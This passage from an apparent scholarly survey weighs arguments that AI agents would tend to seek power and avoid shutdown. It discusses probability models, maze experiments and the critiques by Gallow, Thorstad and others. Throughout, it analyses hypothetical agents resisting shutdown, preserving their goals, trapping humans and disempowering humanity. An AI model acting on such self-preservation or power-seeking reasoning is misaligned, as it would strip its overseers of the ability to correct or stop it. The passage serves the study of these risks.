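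Tarsney also states that the probability of choosing the more powerful position changes smoothly, but this isn't always true. If 99 per cent of customers want only to avoid one place, most of them would be indifferent between the veto ticket and absolute power, and the 0.01 chance of a mistake would make all of those choose the veto ticket. So the problem can still arise when power is nearly absolute. Still, an agent that turns down such power must already expect to get almost everything it wants, or expect the attempt to require sacrifices or be dangerous.

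The argument is therefore strongest for an agent with a good chance of controlling nearly everything. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from it about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power and seeking power often means giving up a quiet, private life.

### Must one agent's power reduce another's?

Power in the formal sense is not always scarce in the way that coal is. If an agent burns the coal in someone's cellar, the owner can't burn it too. But Tarsney's meek friends each have absolute power over the pizza they share, because each will defer to the others. If one of them starts to insist on anchovies, the others can no longer get a pizza without anchovies. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and aren't willing to defer, but he leaves the formal study of this to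 others.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use their model to address J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser's argument that powerful systems would behave ethically because cooperation, too, is useful for most goals. In the model, the agent trades with people only while trade gets it more than force would. Cooperation therefore depends on how strong the agent is relative to people. An agent no stronger than humanity as a whole may find trade the easiest way to get resources, but a much stronger agent may not.

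In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) extended POWER to two agents in a small maze to test how the agents' power is related. One agent, H, represents a human and the other, A, a powerful AI. They first drew many goals for H and calculated H's best plan for each goal while A moved at random. They then fixed H's plans and calculated A's best response for each of A's own goals. For every pair of positions in the maze, they averaged how well each agent did over both agents' goals. H's score measures how well the plans it made for a randomly moving A work when A pursues its own goals instead.

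The maze had 31 cells, so there were 961 pairs of positions. The two agents' goals were statistically independent, and every reward was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one comparison, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor but 0.653 when A was at a junction and had more moves available. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 961 pairs. A correlation of −1 would mean that whenever one agent's POWER was higher, the other's was lower by a proportional amount.

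| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although neither agent wants the other to fail. Harris calls this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. But when the two agents have identical goals, their POWER is perfectly aligned.

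The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because its negative correlations come from giving each agent preferences about the other's position. Harris and simonsdsuo drew a separate reward for every pair of positions, so whenever A moves, as Harris explains in a footnote, H faces a completely different set of rewards. Although the agents' goals are independent, they are both about the same pair of positions. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could pass through each other, H's POWER would depend only on where H was and A's only on where A was, and the correlation across all 961 pairs would be exactly zero.

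Comparing the two columns shows the effects of physical rivalry. If the agents can't share a cell, both have less POWER when they are next to each other. Short-sighted agents therefore have a common interest in keeping apart, which makes the correlation less negative. Far-sighted agents have more to compete over. A's POWER is highest when H is in a dead-end corridor and A is two steps from being able to block the exit. H's POWER is much lower in that corridor. This effect appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate γ rose above 0.9.

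To block the corridor, A would have to stand at its entrance and give up other moves. In reply to a comment on the first post in the series, Harris explains that A prefers to keep its own options open but still values being able to trap H. The comment asked about a car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than 5,000 dollars when both sides know he would have paid up to 10,000. The commitment leaves him fewer prices to choose from, but it makes accepting 5,000 the seller's best response. He seems to gain power by giving up options, but he also gains a final outcome that wasn't available before, getting the car for 5,000 dollars. When other agents respond to what an agent does, we have to count the outcomes it can bring about as well as the moves it can make.

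Harris acknowledges that these results are "anecdotal examples" and not a systematic study. The posts describe only a few of the hundreds of experiments, all in very simple worlds. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how A moved while H was learning. The design also gives A a large advantage because H never revises its plans, whereas a person who noticed a robot moving towards the end of the corridor might leave.

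## Do results about randomly drawn goals predict what actual agents will do?

Harris and simonsdsuo drew the goals of the agents in their maze at random. Engineers who build a real agent instead reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, hoping to end up with one of the few goals they would be happy with. So even if most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, we need a further premise about how a particular agent got its goal before we can conclude that it will probably avoid shutdown.

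### From a count to a probability

Suppose 1,000 possible goals favour staying switched on for each goal that favours shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can establish majorities of this kind. If training is equally likely to produce any of these goals, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the agent will avoid shutdown. But if training is on average 9,000 times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as one that favours staying on, the odds are 9 to 1 that the agent will accept shutdown. The odds are the ratio of the two counts multiplied by the ratio of the average probabilities per goal.

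Deliberate selection often overcomes ratios much larger than 9,000 to one. Nearly all strings of a hundred letters are gibberish, but nearly all the strings of that length in a novel make sense because someone chose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to specify some permutations of a goal than others. Their theorems about orbits hold regardless, but to forecast what agents will do, we also have to assume that training doesn't strongly favour the minority of goals that lead an agent to accept shutdown.

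### Coffee, tea and cups

If an observer gives all goals equal weight because she doesn't know which are more likely, her answer depends on how she describes the outcomes, just as POWER did when we listed the coast's beaches separately.

Suppose an agent with randomly drawn goals can visit a coffee bar or a tea bar. If the only outcomes are coffee and tea, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it prefers the coffee bar half the time. Now suppose the coffee bar has red and blue cups, and we count coffee in each colour as a separate outcome. If the three outcomes are equally likely to be the favourite, the agent prefers the coffee bar two thirds of the time. With ten cup colours, it prefers the coffee bar ten times in eleven.

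Each of these calculations satisfies Tarsney's conditions for a random agent, but the observer can't accept them all. The probability would go back to a half if the observer knew that the agent didn't care about the colour of the cup, because coffee would then be worth the same to the agent in either one. But the observer is supposed to know nothing about what agents tend to care about, so they can't assume this, even if hardly anyone cares about the colour of a cup.

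Thorstad uses a similar example against the argument about shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can be off forever or settle in any of three rooms. Being off is best for a quarter of the goals in a typical orbit, so the agent avoids shutdown three times in four. Now replace the off state with Dreamland, a network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 of the 100 states now available, the best state is in Dreamland for 97 per cent of the goals in a typical orbit. By the same reasoning, the agent will almost certainly go to Dreamland and stay there, where it is about as harmless as if it were off.

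Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but engineers could then remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

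The second reply seems correct, but it doesn't necessarily defeat the argument. A defender could say that the states an agent can reach by staying on differ in ways that matter to most useful goals. For example, an agent that supplies a city with paperclips cares about the city, and it can affect the city in many ways while it is on but in very few from Dreamland. This is reasonable, but it depends on the premise that training will give agents goals about the outside world, which we can't establish by counting states.

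### What random desires favour

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires. He sets aside his doubts about whether she would need desires at all and whether training her for a task would make her more likely to want to do it. But he rejects the claim that, if her desires are random, it will probably be rational for her to pursue the things on Bostrom's list, such as her own survival, better technology and more resources.

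Suppose an agent, Sia, has to make a single choice, and each action leads to different outcomes. Gallow proves that, under his assumptions, she is exactly as likely to prefer any one action to another as the reverse, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. In a choice between three actions, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking each one, so none has more than a 50 per cent chance.

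Sia may still be more likely to pick one of the three actions than another. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, another is a fair coin toss between two outcomes, and a third is an even lottery between four. If her desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve, she picks the certain outcome with probability 0.38, the coin toss with probability 0.33 and the lottery with probability 0.29. The lottery averages her desires for four outcomes, so its value to her is seldom extreme. The certain outcome is more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow therefore finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. He sees no reason to think that this bias favours acquiring resources or technology. It may even count against cognitive enhancement, since Sia can't easily predict what she will choose once she is more intelligent.

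Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose *a*. She may also care about whether she changes. There are then three possible outcomes: *a* or *b* with her old desires, or *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her old desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation doesn't depend on such a requirement, because he only assumes that Sia compares the outcomes using her current desires.

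The remaining bias Gallow identifies is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize every day for 100 days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will refuse the first one with probability 0.99. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open and shows that this bias can be very strong.

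But the bias is towards choices that *could* lead to further choices, even if they could also lead to none. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. If she can play at most nine rounds, she has ten possible plans, one for each number of rounds she might play before stopping, from zero to nine. Nine of these plans begin with roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she has a 90% chance of choosing roulette first.

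The biases can also conflict. When readers asked about a draft of the paper, Gallow pointed out that more plans begin with an action that opens up further choices, but that these plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be stronger. It also isn't clear how the biases would apply to a plan to get rid of humanity. People force decisions on an agent, so a world without them might offer it fewer choices.

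Gallow suggests that critics should object to his probability distribution over desires, and challenges them to say which one they would use instead. His assumption that desires for different outcomes are independent seems too strong. If the last 99 prizes were identical spoons, an agent that valued one would value them all, and it would refuse the first prize only about half the time. Correcting the assumption can therefore weaken the biases he finds as well as create new ones. We can't tell which will happen without knowing which outcomes the agent will regard as similar.

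Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow without using any distribution over goals. If a robot is to deliver milk in twenty minutes, switching it off after ten will stop it from succeeding. The same is true of any goal that takes time and needs the agent to keep running. So an agent can expect to do worse if a human might intervene, provided that the agent regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect the intervention to correct a mistake. A robot that is unsure of its goal may instead gain by letting a human decide, as in the off-switch game.

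This is a good answer to Gallow's doubts about survival, at least for agents with such goals. It replaces an assumption about all possible goals with one about a particular agent's goal, which we may be able to check. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, if guarding its switch made the milk late, the robot might lose more than it gained.

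### Useful for a goal, pursued by an agent

Thorstad, like Gallow, separates the claim that some things are useful for a wide range of goals (*Goal Realization*) from the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them (*Goal Pursuit*). The argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity needs a still stronger claim, which is that agents would pursue these things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered (*Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*). Thorstad rejects the assumption that Goal Realization implies either of the other two claims, and he argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

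His example is robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

A utility function combines everything an agent cares about, including any scruples, so if seizing resources is optimal for the whole function, an optimal agent will seize them. The theorems therefore don't simply infer that agents will pursue whatever is useful. But shuffling the values of outcomes gives scruples no special likelihood. A goal that ranks a quiet life above a successful robbery counts the same as one that ranks them the other way round. The bank example is therefore best understood as an objection to treating all these goals as equally likely.

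Thorstad makes that objection directly with another example. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values make helping her the best choice. Adding more crimes makes an even larger share of the assignments favour committing one, but he is no more likely to do so. Similarly, a well-trained agent might accept shutdown even if most permutations of its goal would favour resisting.

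This argument seems decisive against reading the counts as probabilities, but it doesn't show that the true probability is low. We trust Thorstad with the old lady because we know a lot about how people acquire their values, and we know less about how artificial agents acquire theirs. He argues that a superintelligent agent could learn that disempowering humanity is wrong even if its training and capacity for moral learning were far from perfect. But an agent might know what people think is wrong without caring about it, so his claim also needs evidence.

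In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin supposes that an intelligent agent could have any goal and asks the more general question of what it means for something to *promote* a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and argues that neither kind can support a dangerous form of instrumental convergence. He therefore rejects the premise that resources and the like promote nearly every goal in a sense that should worry us.

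The agent that wants ten paperclips shows why the meaning matters. Suppose it will certainly succeed if it makes them now, will succeed with probability 0.95 if it first tries to seize a power station, and will fail if it does nothing. Trying to seize the station raises its chances compared with doing nothing but lowers them compared with making the paperclips now. If promoting a goal only means improving on doing nothing, many things promote most goals, but knowing this tells us little about what agents will do. The formal models avoid this ambiguity because an expected-utility maximiser compares each action with all its alternatives. Sharadin's question therefore matters more for informal statements such as Bostrom's.

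### Goals that fit the training

The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent. Thorstad calls this designer neutrality in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and complains that such theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to improve on the theorems by taking training into account. They assume that training gives an agent some goal from the *training-compatible* set, meaning the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received. They then argue formally that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if given the choice in a new situation.

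Knowing how an agent was trained may not change the share of possible goals that favor avoiding shutdown. Suppose engineers have trained a robot to sort parcels instead of leaving them on the floor. Every goal that ranks sorted parcels above parcels on the floor is compatible with this training. The robot must now choose between being switched off and settling in one of three rooms. None of these four outcomes appeared in its training, so rearranging the values that a compatible goal assigns to them gives another compatible goal. If we weight these goals equally, being off is best for a quarter of them, and the robot avoids shutdown with probability 3/4, the same as without any training.

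The result changes if the training covers shutdown. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, training has set the value of being off to 0.9, and each room's value is still equally likely to be anything in the range. The probability that all three rooms are worth less than 0.9 is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the robot usually accepts shutdown.

Drawing only from training-compatible goals improves on drawing from every possible goal because it takes account of what the designers did. This partly answers the complaint about designer neutrality, but we still need a premise about how likely each compatible goal is. Clark observes that the result comes from analysis, not experiment, and that it replaces the idealisation of an optimal agent with another idealisation.

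There is some evidence that training doesn't select at random among the goals compatible with it. Thorstad describes an experiment by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. This goal was compatible with its training but hardly random, since keys had always been part of how it succeeded. An agent whose goals stay close to those of its training may still do what its designers intended in unfamiliar situations, but it may also come to want more and more of something that was once only a means. Thorstad adds that agents like this one are very simple, and he expects systems with broader training to make such mistakes less often.

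Krakovna and Kramar's result also does little to answer the objection about pursuit. As Thorstad says, it concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not acquiring power. An agent might avoid shutdown by hiding, or by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. We would need another argument to show that it would disempower anyone.

### Agents that dislike power

An agent might also be averse to power in itself, and refuse to take control of a city even when doing so would serve all its other aims. Tarsney concedes that if such an aversion can be arbitrarily strong, we can no longer be certain that any agent will choose any particular action, so no form of power is absolutely convergent. But he thinks the weaker forms of convergence may still hold. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is natural to suppose that an intrinsic aversion to power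 is as likely as an intrinsic attraction to it.

We can check this in the simplest case, where the more powerful position includes every option of the weaker one. Let *g* be what the agent gains from the extra options, which is never negative, and let *x* be how much it likes having power for its own sake, which is negative if it dislikes power. The agent chooses the more powerful position when *g* + *x* is above zero. Suppose half of all agents like power and half dislike it. Those who like power choose the more powerful position, and so do those whose dislike is smaller than their gain. If a fifth of the agents who dislike power gain enough to choose it anyway, the probability that an agent chooses the more powerful position is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

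So Tarsney seems to be right, at least in this case. The argument about twins extends his conclusion to positions that we can compare only by swapping outcomes in pairs, as long as liking and disliking are equally likely at every strength and don't depend on the agent's other preferences. But the tendency towards power weakens the more these attitudes outweigh what the agent could gain. If every agent's attitude outweighed its gain, an agent would be equally likely to choose either option.

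The reply depends entirely on our ignorance of agents' goals. Suppose designers make nine agents in ten dislike power, and for only a fifth of those does the gain from power outweigh the dislike. If the remaining tenth all choose the more powerful position, the probability that an agent chooses it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Thorstad points out that most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing, and designers have obvious reasons to want agents that feel the same way. Tarsney's argument gives no reason to think designers will fail. He says himself that he hasn't argued that real agents' goals will be close to random, and that these agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

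### Is an even chance enough?

Tarsney also suggests that the exact probabilities may not matter much, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Gallow stresses that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do it. If we ask someone to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but we shouldn't expect either.

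Both points are correct. A disaster doesn't have to be probable to justify precautions. But we need a reason for whatever probability we assign, and the coffee cup example shows that if we start from ignorance, we can get very different probabilities depending on how we list the outcomes. An even chance of power-seeking is a reasonable cause for alarm if it comes from evidence about how agents acquire their goals, but a much weaker one if it comes only from treating attraction and aversion alike.

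For this reason, Tarsney combines instrumental convergence with a premise about designers. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, and if it is hard to give an agent the goals one intends, then designers about to deploy an agent shouldn't be extremely confident that they have trained this tendency out of it. The argument holds even if goals aren't random, as long as training sometimes produces unintended goals and enough of the unintended goals it might produce would favour power.

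Critics can still dispute how often training gives agents the wrong goals, and how far those goals are from the intended ones. Thorstad thinks large language models are less likely than simple agents to take a badly stated goal literally. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting every living person with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a model can recognise a badly stated goal, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task with real resources. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether it will be hard to align artificial agents well enough to remove undesirable tendencies.
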